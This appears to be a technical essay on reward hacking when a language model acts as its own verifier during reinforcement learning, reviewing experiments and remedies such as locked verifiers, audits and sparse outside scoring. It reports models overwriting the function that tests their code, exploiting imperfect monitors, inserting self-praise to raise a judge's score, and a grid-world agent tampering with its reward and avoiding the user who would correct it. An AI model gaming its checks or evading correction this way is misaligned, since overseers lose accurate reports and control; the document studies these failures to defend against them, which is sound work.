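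Coding experiments with a small language model are consistent with this arithmetic. The model could overwrite the function that tested its code, and without a defence the share of outputs that did so rose from about one in a thousand to a large majority. With a perfect monitor, penalties and screening each prevented nearly all of this hacking. With imperfect monitors, penalties stopped hacking more reliably than screening, but false alarms did more damage to the model's coding ability under penalties. In some runs the monitor became less accurate during training, possibly because the policy had begun to exploit it too.

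An audit is a more expensive second judgement, a trustworthy label for an output that the verifier has accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* turns audits into a correction to the weights. The simplest version would lower the probability of the audited hacks, $p_{H_A}$, by stepping against its gradient. That step can also suppress correct answers, because they depend on the same weights. The method therefore removes the part of the step that lies along the reward gradient $g_R$:

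$$u=-\lambda\Big(I-\frac{g_R\,g_R^{\top}}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\Big)\nabla p_{H_A}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The remaining component is orthogonal to $g_R$, so to first order it does not change the acceptance rate. Since every accepted output is either a hack or a correct answer, any probability that the correction removes from hacks must go to correct answers.

In the digit-replacement task, GRPO alone ended at 2.2% accuracy. With the correction, the model reached 97.2% when every accepted output was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were audited. Partial audits worked well at least partly because the task was built around one hack, copying the hint, so audited examples closely resembled unaudited ones. But the formal guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack that the policy can still produce. If a policy had many unrelated hacks, audits of some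 would give little information about how to suppress the others.

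## How shared weights let training change the verifier itself

With a frozen verifier, measured reward can rise only if the solutions change. With shared weights, it can also rise through rewriting.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let $v_\theta(x,y)$ be the probability that the model, in its verifier role, accepts solution $y$ to problem $x$. If the model's own verdict is the reward, the average reward on the problem is

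$$J_{\text{self}}(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,v_\theta(x,y).$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{self}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,v_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,]}_{\text{policy term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x,y)\,]}_{\text{verdict term}}.$$

The policy term moves probability towards solutions the verifier already scores highly. With a frozen verifier, this term is the whole gradient, so it accounts for both real improvement and exploitation of the verifier. The verdict term raises the scores of solutions the model already writes, whether they are right or wrong.

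Suppose that on the counting problem the model writes the correct 46 half the time and the wrong 52 the other half. As verifier it accepts 46 with probability 0.9 and 52 with probability 0.3, so its average reward is 0.6. Give the model two adjustable numbers: the log-odds of writing 46, and an amount added to the log-odds of accepting any solution at all. The reward rises with each of them at these rates:

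$$\text{solving: } 0.5\cdot0.5\cdot(0.9-0.3)=0.15,$$
$$\text{leniency: } 0.5\cdot0.9\cdot0.1+0.5\cdot0.3\cdot0.7=0.15.$$

Gradient ascent would at first make this model a better solver and a more lenient judge at the same rate. If the model wrote 46 only 10% of the time, the slopes would be 0.054 for solving and 0.198 for leniency, so on a hard problem, leniency raises the reward faster. Leniency also allows a higher maximum reward. A model that always solved the problem but left its verifier unchanged would earn 0.9, because the verifier rejects a tenth of correct solutions. A model that approved everything would earn 1 without solving the problem any more often than before.

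A real model's weights do not divide neatly into one number for solving and another for leniency. Whether the verdict term enters the update depends on how the developer implements the reward.

### What happens to the verdict during an update

One option is to backpropagate through the verdict, which must be a smooth function of the weights, such as the model's logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) for the word "yes". The training program can then compute $\nabla_\theta v_\theta$ directly, and the gradient includes the full verdict term.

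A sampled verdict is a word and has no such derivative, but the developer can treat it as part of the model's output and reward it. The model writes a solution, then a verdict $d$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), and all the tokens of the combined output share the reward $d$. If $V_\theta(d\mid x,y)$ is the probability of writing verdict $d$, the verdict tokens contribute

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,d\,\nabla_\theta\log V_\theta(d\mid x,y)\,]=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x,y)\,].$$

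This is the verdict term again, now estimated from samples. A developer could introduce it by accident, simply by leaving out a token mask.

The remaining option is to hold the reward constant. The program collects the verdicts, turns them into advantages and updates only the tokens of the solutions. The verdict term drops out, but the verifier still changes, because its weights do. If an update moves the weights by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ the update direction, the score of a solution $y$ changes by approximately

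$$\Delta v(y)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x,y)\cdot g.$$

This change is a side effect. It can be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on how the two roles use the weights.

### When GRPO rewards leniency

Training on $J_{\text{self}}$ makes the verifier more lenient, because training increases reward and a more lenient verifier gives more reward. This is the usual argument for expecting collapse. GRPO, however, uses only differences from the group's average. If four solutions score 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 and the verifier adds 0.1 to every score, the average also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change.

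The same cancellation applies to a smooth verdict. The advantages in a group sum to zero whatever the scores are, so differentiating through them does not push the verifier towards uniform leniency, at least at the first step after sampling. Training through a smooth verdict favours leniency only where the developer maximises the raw score.

Rewarded verdict tokens escape the cancellation, because "yes" and "no" are then themselves among the outputs that GRPO compares. Take the verdicts (1, 0, 1, 0), with advantages (+1, −1, +1, −1). The update makes the two "yes" verdicts more likely and the two "no" verdicts less likely, and both changes make the verifier more lenient. If the verifier is equally likely to accept each solution, with probability $v$, the average push on the log-odds of "yes" is

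$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,(d_i-v)=\sigma,$$

the standard deviation of the group's verdicts. It is positive for every split group and zero for a unanimous one. Acceptance therefore climbs until every verdict is "yes", and from then on the reward provides nothing to reverse the change.

With a constant reward the effect on the verifier takes a different form. Leaving out the division by length, one group changes the score of any solution $y$ by

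$$\Delta v(y)\approx\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_i A_i\,k(y,y_i),\qquad k(y,y_i)=\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x,y)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

$k(y,y_i)$ measures how much the verifier's score for $y$ rises when the model becomes more likely to write $y_i$. The sum depends only on how $k$ differs between accepted and rejected solutions, so it is zero if $k$ is the same for every solution in the group. The verifier may still become more lenient over many updates, but GRPO neither rewards nor corrects this drift.

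If the drift raises every score in a group above the pass mark, the verdicts become unanimous and the learning signal disappears. Equal inflation can do nothing worse under a constant reward. Training actively rewards a collapse to always answering yes only when the objective contains a raw smooth score or the verdict tokens also receive the reward. Unequal changes can do more harm, because if a wrong solution's score overtakes a correct one's, the advantages swap signs and the generator learns from a false ranking.

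### Self-reinforcement under a constant reward

A constant reward can still feed on itself. Majority voting has no verdict tokens to reward, but its standard still moves with the weights, because the model's own answers set it. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses a model of this process with $N$ problems, each with two possible answers. The log-odds $z_i$ of giving one answer and not the other depend partly on a parameter that belongs to problem $i$ and partly on one that all the problems share. On average, training changes them at the rate

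$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

Here $F$ is the push towards a problem's current majority answer, $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. If half the problems lean each way, $\langle F\rangle$ is zero and training reinforces each problem's own majority answer. Sampling noise upsets this balance, and with three samples per problem, a shared bias then grows as long as the model gives its preferred answers less than about 79% of the time.

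Each problem's own push shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training problems, while the shared push does not. With a larger training set, problems therefore stay undecided for longer, which gives the bias more time to grow. Past a critical number of problems, all of them end with the same answer and the reward rises to its maximum. Ding developed the theory to explain an earlier finding that label-free training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

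GRPO's comparison within the group does not prevent this, because the shared parameter favours one answer over the other and so affects group members differently. Ding tested the mechanism in a small transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory's predictions from the initial weights ranked runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. The end state also differs from always-yes collapse because the generator's answers become uniform.

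Self-assigned rewards tend to err towards leniency. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked several self-rewarding methods on arithmetic problems and found that undeserved rewards increasingly outweighed undeserved rejections. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards with deliberately added errors, and undeserved rewards did more damage than undeserved rejections at the same overall error rate. An undeserved rejection weakens the push towards a correct solution, whereas an undeserved reward gives a wrong solution a positive advantage. By this measure, a verifier that drifts towards leniency does more harm than one that drifts equally far towards strictness.

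### Soft-SVeRL's run without safeguards

Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's language model Command R7B in a self-verification loop. A separate model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. During training, Command R7B answered these questions about its own responses, and its answers set the reward. The researchers measured accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden keyword. Without safeguards, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

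Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to always-yes collapse and give two causes. The first, which they call correlated priors, is that the generator and verifier start with the same biases, so the model may be most overconfident when judging the responses it writes most easily. The second is gradient coupling. With shared weights, training can raise the measured reward either by improving the responses or by making the verifier more permissive, and nothing in ordinary optimisation favours improving the responses.

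Gradient coupling, described this way, is the verdict term. Under GRPO, this term rewards leniency only if the reward was applied to the verdict tokens, and Dash and colleagues do not specify whether it was. The caption to their plot of the run describes generator and verifier as "optimized jointly" on the verifier's own reward signal, which suggests that the verdict tokens did receive the reward. The algorithm for their full method suggests otherwise, because it applies the checklist score only to the responses and updates the verdicts separately, using labelled examples and a penalty on "yes". Without those two safeguards, the verdict tokens would receive no direct update. The appendix lists GRPO, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, but not which tokens the reward updated.

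If the reward applied to the verdict tokens as well as the responses, training rewarded leniency, and gradient coupling is enough to explain it. If it applied only to the responses, the objective never favoured a permissive verifier, and any leniency was a side effect of learning to write responses differently.

On either reading, a completed collapse cannot explain the lost accuracy. Once the verifier approves everything, the reward produces no update, and this run had no KL penalty to move the weights. The model must have lost its 19 points earlier, while the verdicts still differed and often enough favoured the worse response. GRPO may make the last stage before unanimity especially damaging, because in a group of eight with a single rejection, the rejected response gets an advantage of −2.65 even if the rejection was arbitrary.

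A run with a frozen verifier suggests that sharing the weights mattered. When Dash and colleagues used the initial model as a fixed verifier, exploiting it did not lower accuracy, which was 73.83% after 200 steps, practically where it had started. The comparison is loose because the frozen run was half as long and its figure comes from the best-performing learning rate.

Correlated priors, by contrast, can inflate self-reward without any change in the verifier. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without a reference. It was then trained to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that suppressed reasoning. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while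 true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Zhou then froze the original judge and showed it the model's wrong answers from before and after training. Its false positive rate was 65% on the earlier answers and 89% on the later ones. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. False positive rates also rose for judges with entirely separate weights, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A control run that rewarded exact matches with the reference answer produced no such increase.

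A rising self-reward is therefore no evidence that the verifier has changed. Let $f(\pi,V)$ be the rate at which verifier $V$ accepts the wrong solutions of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ and $V'$ be the policy and verifier after training. The change in the false positive rate splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(\pi',V')-f(\pi,V)=\underbrace{f(\pi',V)-f(\pi,V)}_{\text{new solutions, old verifier}}+\underbrace{f(\pi',V')-f(\pi',V)}_{\text{new solutions, new verifier}}.$$

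Zhou's frozen judge measures the part due to new solutions, which was 24 percentage points. The rest is the direct effect of changes to the verifier. But this split takes the final solutions as given, and a generator trained against a changing verifier may arrive at different solutions from one trained against a fixed verifier. Properly separating the two mechanisms requires training with each kind of verifier.

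### The crossed experiment

Chen and Pan did this with Scale-RAE, a model that both produces images and answers questions about them. They used two verifiers. The semantic verifier's score is the logit the model gives "yes" when asked whether an image matches its prompt. The denoising verifier adds noise to a finished image and scores how accurately the model removes it. Each verifier had a shared version, which used the weights being trained, and a frozen version, which used the original weights.

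All four combinations trained the same adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a fixed network), and each ran with five random seeds. Chen and Pan also fixed every other input to the reward, so a frozen verifier always gave the same image and prompt the same score. GRPO treated the reward as a constant, so the shared verifiers could change only as a side effect of training the generator.

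Chen and Pan measured real quality with three separate image-scoring models and two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts, GenEval and DPG-Bench, none of which supplied any reward in this experiment. In the table, diversity is how much the images for the same prompt vary, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

| Verifier | Weights it reads | Change in GenEval (points) | Diversity after training |
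|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

Training can't rewrite a verifier whose weights are frozen, so the 7.6-point fall came from exploiting it. In all five runs, the self-reward rose while the panel's score fell. The images still looked coherent and, by a likelihood measure, stayed within the range typical of the original model, but they no longer matched the prompt. In one, for example, a white truck had become a van.

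Sharing the weights lowered the GenEval score by another 1.8 points. On its own this would be weak evidence that training changed the verifier, since twice the standard error of the original model's score is 2.7 points. Chen and Pan rely on two other measurements. For each run they subtracted the change in the panel's score from the change in self-reward, with both in standard deviations of the original model's scores. This gap was between 4.85 and 6.51 in the five shared runs and between 1.93 and 2.99 in the five frozen ones. If sharing made no difference, the chance of every shared run having a larger gap than every frozen run would be 1 in 252.

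Chen and Pan measured the change in the verifier more directly with a fixed probe. Before training, they prepared 300 prompts, each with one image that satisfied it and one that did not, and they tested each verifier on these images throughout the run. They report the AUC, the probability that the verifier scores the good image above the bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The frozen verifier stayed at 0.812, while the shared verifier fell to a median of 0.630, with all five seeds ending between 0.610 and 0.669. Because the probe images never changed, the whole drop comes from changes in the verifier. The shared verifier did worst on near misses, images that almost fit the prompt, where its median was 0.585.

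Adding the same amount to every score would have left the AUC at 0.812, so the drop shows that the verifier lost part of its ability to rank images. GRPO's comparison within groups does not cancel this kind of change. The experiment is strong evidence that training rewrote the verifier, but it does not demonstrate always-yes collapse because it does not show whether the verifier also became more lenient.

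The denoising runs show that sharing weights does not cause this failure with every kind of verifier. Their GenEval scores hardly changed, and the gap between self-assessment and outside assessment was about the same with shared and frozen weights. Training reduced the models' diversity by about 40%, but their images did not get worse as self-reward rose.

The design isolates the total effect of letting the verifier move. The GenEval results can't be split into 7.6 points of exploiting and 1.8 of rewriting, because a generator may exploit a moving verifier more or less than a fixed one. Freezing the verifier also has a drawback. As the generator's images changed, the correlation between the frozen semantic verifier and the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Between training rounds, Chen and Pan tried updating the verifier on current images that it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered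 briefly each time, but the peak dropped from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. Their eventual fix adds scores from outside the model.

All of this evidence comes from image generation with a smooth score. Training might change the verifier faster or slower in a language model that writes out its verdicts, particularly if those verdicts are also rewarded. Neither Dash and colleagues nor Zhou ran the crossed comparison on text. Chen and Pan found that a second image generator, Show-o2, lost 3.6 GenEval points when trained against a verifier frozen early in the run. This extends the finding about exploitation to another model, but the crossed test for changes to the verifier was run only on Scale-RAE.

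### Rewriting and reward tampering

AI safety research has long considered agents that interfere with their own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The definition excludes exploiting a reward function without altering it.

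Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. One parameter sets the reward for rocks and another sets the reward for diamonds. Each parameter has its own tile, and the agent can switch the parameter between −1 and +1 by stepping on that tile. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

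In this kind of tampering, the agent steps on a tile in the environment, which changes the reward function and raises later rewards. The formal model keeps the reward function's parameters separate from the policy, so the agent can change them only through its actions. With shared weights, no such action is needed, because the optimiser changes the verifier when it updates the generator, between batches of outputs. The change therefore requires no plan and no knowledge of how the reward works, and inspecting individual solutions for signs of interference would not reveal it.

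One remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse has a close parallel in GRPO. In current-reward-function optimisation, an agent judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now. If it also considers how later changes to that function would alter its own behaviour, it may protect the function from correction. In a version of the grid where the function initially rewards rocks by mistake, such an agent avoids the user, who would fix the error, and keeps collecting rocks. Under stated assumptions, an agent that ignores later changes has nothing to gain by influencing the reward function.

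GRPO with a constant reward resembles the agent that ignores later changes. It scores each output with the current verifier, and the update contains no reward for making that verifier more lenient. In the grid, removing the incentive is enough because the parameters change only if someone acts on them. In Chen and Pan's shared-weight runs, the verifier's ranking accuracy still fell, even though the objective did not reward changing the verifier.

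When training rewards the verdict tokens, the result is closer to tampering, because the model's own output sets the reward and writing "yes" earns reward regardless of the solution. The model still does not gain access to a separate reward channel, since the developer has made the verdict one of the actions that training rewards.

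## Keeping a self-judging model tied to outside evidence

A rising self-reward does not show whether the solutions got better or the judge changed, so fixes use evidence that does not depend on the weights being trained. Soft-SVeRL adds labelled examples for the verifier, and Chen and Pan's fix adds outside scores for a small share of the outputs.

### Soft-SVeRL's training loop

In Soft-SVeRL, the model judges its own responses against a checklist. In one example from Dash and colleagues, the instruction is to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", and the three checklist items are the number of bullets, their subject and the absence of that word.

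The model gives several verdicts on every item, and an item passes if at least 75% of them are "yes". A response earns the full reward if every item passes and reduced partial credit otherwise. With three verdicts per item, all three must be "yes", and with eight, at least six must be. If the model says "yes" to a satisfied item 80% of the time, the item passes 51% of the time with three verdicts and 80% with eight. An item on which the model is evenly split passes about 13% of the time with three and 14% with eight. Extra verdicts reduce random error but do not help when the model consistently misjudges an item. They also take more compute, since six items, eight responses and eight verdicts make 384 judgements per instruction.

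The verifier also trains on a fixed set of labelled examples. Each contains an instruction, a response, one checklist item and a label for whether the response satisfies that item. The model samples a group of verdicts for each example and earns a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label.

Further verifier examples come from the current run, a practice called replay. An item enters the training data as satisfied if at least 75% of its verdicts are "yes", and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5% are. Items in between are left out. With eight verdicts, a positive example needs at least six approvals and a negative one has at most three. A positive label requires stronger agreement because false positives are the main danger in self-verification.

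The last safeguard penalises approvals given to failed responses. It takes each response on which at least one item failed, finds the items that still received a "yes", and makes those "yes" verdicts less likely. Dash and colleagues derive the idea from the KL-penalised optimum. Let $R_\phi(x,y)$ be the checklist reward from a verifier with weights $\phi$, let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for that reward, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty. Then

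$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y')]\Big).$$

A change to the verifier makes a good response $y$ more likely only if it raises $y$'s score relative to the average score of the policy's outputs. If the change raises every score equally, the two terms cancel. The penalty roughly approximates the second term. Dash and colleagues apply it only to failed responses, because lowering the scores of all responses would also suppress deserved approvals.

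Even so, the penalty can hit correct verdicts. If a response has three bullets about Paris but uses the word "travel", it fails one item, and the penalty can then lower the verifier's correct "yes" on the other two. The full objective adds the three parts with adjustable weights:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}},$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the checklist reward, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ the reward for matching labels and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ the rate of approvals on failed responses.

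These safeguards may prevent the verifier from collapsing into always answering "yes", but they could hardly reverse a complete collapse, because they work only while it still rejects some responses. After such a collapse, every response would count as a success, so there would be no failures to penalize and replay would add only positive examples. The labelled store would still contain items whose correct answer is "no", but the verifier would score zero on every attempt at them, and GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group.

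### What the safeguards gained

Dash and colleagues tested the safeguards in runs of 100 steps and measured accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The scores below for fixed verifiers, which gave one verdict per item, are from step 200.

| Verifier and safeguards | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 73.89% |
| Self, labelled examples, 3 verdicts, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77% |
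| Self, same with penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56% |
| Self, with replay added | 100 | 76.27% |
| Self, with replay and 8 verdicts | 100 | 77.02% |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate and larger model | 200 | 82.41% |

Each added safeguard raised accuracy by less than a point, or about four prompts out of 541. With 541 prompts, a single score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Testing the models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but the value of any one safeguard remains uncertain. The total gain of 3.1 points is more credible, though small. All four self-judging runs used labelled examples, so we can't tell from these results how much the examples contributed.

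The best self-judging run finished 3.2 points above the run with the frozen initial model, in half as many steps. This doesn't show that sharing weights helped, because the frozen verifier had no labelled examples to learn from and gave fewer verdicts. A larger outside verifier produced a much larger gain, 8.5 points in 200 steps. The 100-step runs were too short to test the safeguards fully. The run without them had lost 19 points by step 400, and a safeguard that only delayed such a loss could look successful at step 100.

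### Labels that the model makes for itself

Replay's thresholds select confident verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose the verifier overlooks the word "travel" and approves that item in seven of its eight verdicts. Replay then stores the item as satisfied, and verifier training rewards "yes" on it and discourages the one correct verdict, which makes the error more frequent. The labelled examples can contradict even a unanimous mistake, because their answers do not come from the current verifier. However, a fixed store of examples may not contain the errors that the generator has learned to make since training began.

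A frozen verifier also becomes stale. The rank correlation between the verifier and Chen and Pan's outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18, where 1 means that two judges put the outputs in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. If the scores are roughly normal, the verifier and the panel agreed on which of two images was better about 78% of the time at first and about 56% of the time at the end, where 50% is chance.

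The verifier had not changed, so the loss of agreement came entirely from the new images. A correlation can also fall because outputs become too similar in quality to rank. That explanation is less likely here because the images for a given prompt stayed about 91% as varied as before, although varied images can still be similar in quality.

Retraining the verifier on current outputs is the obvious way to keep it from going stale, but it requires new labels. Chen and Pan's verifier generated its own labels over five rounds of 2,000 steps each, and each recovery was weaker than the last. The recoveries peaked at 0.50 after the first update and 0.19 after the fourth, which correspond to about 67% and 56% agreement on pairs. Soft-SVeRL's replay also uses self-generated labels and appeared to help, but the run lasted only 100 steps and included labelled examples as well.

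### Locking a copy of the verifier

Chen and Pan's repair is to freeze the verifier after a warm-up. For the first 250 of 2,000 steps, the reward comes from the shared weights, so the verifier changes along with the generator. The training program then saves a copy of those weights and takes the reward from this frozen copy, while the generator continues to learn. The warm-up is meant to let the verifier adapt to the generator's early changes, which would soon make a verifier frozen at the start out of date.

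To test the lock, Chen and Pan measured how far self-reward had risen relative to the panel's score, in standard deviations. This gap was 3.42 larger with fully shared weights than with a frozen verifier, but only 0.37 larger with the locked copy, so locking removed 89% of the effect of sharing. A less strict alternative, which took the reward from a slowly moving average of the shared weights, left a difference of 1.96. The 0.37 that remained after locking probably arose during the warm-up, when training could still change the verifier.

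Locking did not stop the generator from exploiting the verifier. The panel's score still fell by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.19 under shared weights. On GenEval, which measures how well images match their prompts, the score fell from 0.495 before training to 0.449.

The evidence for the warm-up itself is mixed. A verifier frozen from the start did about as well on the panel's score, which fell by 0.58. The warm-up looks more useful on GenEval, where the locked copy lost 4.6 points (hundredths of the score) and the verifier frozen from the start lost 7.6. Those figures come from separate sets of runs.

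### Outside scores for a few outputs

To counter the remaining exploitation, Chen and Pan send a small share of the images to the outside panel. They choose the images with a by-product of the lock. The shared weights can still judge images, even though their verdicts no longer set the reward. For an image $y$, let

$$h(y)=R_{\text{current}}(y)-R_{\text{locked}}(y)$$

be the difference between the current verifier's score and the locked copy's. A large positive value means that the current verifier has become more generous towards that image since the lock. The procedure then runs as follows:

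1. In each step the generator produces 12 images for one prompt, and the program calculates $h$ for each.
2. It averages $h^2$ over the group and keeps a running average across steps. If the running average is high compared with the previous 200 steps, the step qualifies for outside scoring.
3. The three images with the largest $h$ go to the panel. To score 1/16 of all images, the program sets the threshold so that a quarter of steps qualify, because three of 12 images is also a quarter.
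4. The panel's scores, converted to the scale of the self-reward, replace the self-reward for those three images.
5. A line fitted to recent outside scores, $b_0+b_1h$, predicts how far the self-reward of the other images is off, and the program adds this correction to their rewards.

The fitted slope $b_1$ was negative after the lock, so the correction lowered the reward for images that the current verifier overrated. Because the correction varies with $h$, it can change how images rank within a group. A uniform correction would largely disappear when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

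The full method also changes the self-reward. The locked verifier scores each image at four levels of added noise and sums the results, which makes it harder for an image to score well through some feature of the finished version alone. The table shows results as components are added one at a time. It also includes a second image generator, Show-o2, which has a different architecture and a much higher starting score.

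| Source of the reward | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.495 | 0.730 |
| Locked verifier alone | 0.449 | 0.694 |
| Plus outside scores for 1/16 of images | 0.544 | 0.755 |
| Plus self-reward at four noise levels | 0.585 | 0.780 |
| Plus selection by drift and correction of the rest | 0.602 | 0.792 |
| Outside judge on every image | 0.560 | 0.768 |
| Panel on every image | 0.515 | 0.743 |

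Scale-RAE gained 15.3 points over the locked verifier alone, of which 9.5 came from the outside scores, 4.1 from the noise levels, and 1.7 from selection with correction. Selection helped more when fewer images had outside scores. It added 3.4 points over a fixed schedule with 1/64 of images scored, but only 0.2 with a quarter scored. Show-o2's gains followed the same order.

The outside judge in the table is a separate 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that, like the self-verifier, checks whether the image matches its prompt. The full method beat it on both generators and took 2.9 seconds per step on Scale-RAE, compared with 10.4 for the outside judge. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, human raters preferred the full method's images for faithfulness to the prompt in 61% of non-tied judgements and saw no clear difference in visual quality.

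More outside scoring did not always help. When Chen and Pan used the panel without the noise levels, the GenEval score peaked at 0.544 with 1/16 of the images scored, then fell to 0.531 with a quarter scored and 0.515 with all of them scored. With every image scored, the panel's score rose by 1.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 under the full method. The panel is a fixed verifier with its own flaws, which the generator probably exploited.

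The part of the method that uses noise levels depends on how these image generators work, and a language model has no direct equivalent. Chen and Pan suggest scoring unfinished outputs instead. Without that part, scoring 1/16 of images on a fixed schedule came within 1.6 points of the outside judge on Scale-RAE and 1.3 on Show-o2, but did not beat it.

### Why a KL penalty was not enough

A KL penalty would be easier to apply as a defence, since it needs no outside scores. Chen and Pan tried seven penalty strengths with five random seeds each. Without a penalty, self-reward rose by 3.89 and the panel's score fell by 1.19. With the strongest penalty, self-reward rose by only 0.69 and the panel's score fell by 0.07. The penalty had slowed all learning, whether or not that learning improved the images.

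Chen and Pan counted a run as successful if self-reward rose by at least 1.9 and the panel's score fell by no more than 0.17. None of the 35 runs met both conditions. The locked verifier with 1/16 of images scored externally met both, as self-reward rose by 1.9 and the panel's score fell by 0.03.

This comparison favours outside scoring in two ways. First, the KL runs took their reward from the shared verifier, so the penalty had to counter rewriting of the verifier as well as exploitation of it, while the other method used the lock to deal with rewriting. Second, Chen and Pan judged success by outside scores from the same panel that the other method used. Combining a KL penalty with a locked verifier would make a fairer comparison. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that exploited images remained typical of the original model, since there is little reason to expect a penalty on distance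 from that model to suppress them more than good images.

### Self-rewarding language models

In all the text experiments, self-assigned rewards needed correction, although none of the experiments combined a locked verifier with sparse outside scores. Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several kinds of reward and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. Accuracy started at 25.7% and fell to 13.4% when the model judged its own answers. It rose to 33.0% when the model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer, and to 38.9% when the rewards came from true labels.

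Self-judging did help on simple arithmetic, where it raised a smaller model's accuracy from 41.5% to 48.3%, but using true labels raised it to 93.2%. These runs compare whole methods, so they do not separate the effect of changes in the judge from the effect of exploiting its existing errors.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the smaller model on arithmetic with majority-vote rewards and used the true answers to correct a random share of the undeserved rewards. Without corrections, accuracy reached 57.6%. Correcting 10% of the undeserved rewards raised it to 66.6%, correcting 30% to 75.4%, 50% to 83.1%, and all of them to 96.0%. The first tenth added 9 points, while the last half added an average of less than 3 points per tenth. Restoring every reward that had been wrongly withheld raised accuracy to only 74.8%. A developer could find about a tenth of the undeserved rewards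 by checking a random tenth of the rewarded answers, so the result supports sparse outside checking.

Tan and colleagues' own remedy uses no outside labels. It trains two copies of the model on different problems, pools their answers and sets rewards by majority vote. Majority answers get less weight when confidence is low, and the copies are then merged into one model. The method scored 37.5% on the six mathematics benchmarks, close to the 38.9% reached with true labels. The gap was much wider on arithmetic, where even four copies reached only 71.5%.

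Voting cannot correct an error that the copies share. When their combined vote was wrong, the average error in the reward was 65.5% of its full range, and choosing answers by confidence reduced it only to 50.5%. The combined vote's accuracy advantage over the average copy also shrank, from 4.9 points 40% of the way through training to 2.1 points at the end.

Judges from different model families can share errors too. Zhou gave the answers of a model trained on its own verdicts to judges from three model families, accepting an answer only if all three approved it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, even though two of the three judges had no connection to the model being trained. Training against the panel's joint verdict did not solve the problem. If a judge has separate weights, training the generator doesn't change it, but its verdicts are independent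 evidence only if its mistakes differ from the generator's.

Zhou obtained far better results by changing the order of the judge's work. When the judge had an answer in front of it and instructions to recompute the problem, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

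$$\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;1-\text{the judge's own accuracy},$$

where the accuracy is measured on the problems that the generator got wrong. In this experiment the limit was about 7%. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero.

The conditions were favourable because the answer format that kept the generator's accuracy low did not hold back the judge, which could solve about 93% of the problems the generator had missed. If both roles reasoned equally well, the judge would make the same mistakes as the generator more often, and the limit would be much looser. The method also needs answers that a program can match, so it would not work for a request such as three bullet points about Paris.

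Fixed rules can check part of an output even when there is no single correct answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict what a software environment will return to an agent. These models can learn to insert praise of their own predictions, which raises the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. To counter this, part of the reward comes from a rule-based check. Self-praise then doesn't raise the reward for passages with only one correct result, though the reward for other passages still depends on the judge.

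## When combined rewards pay the model to answer wrongly

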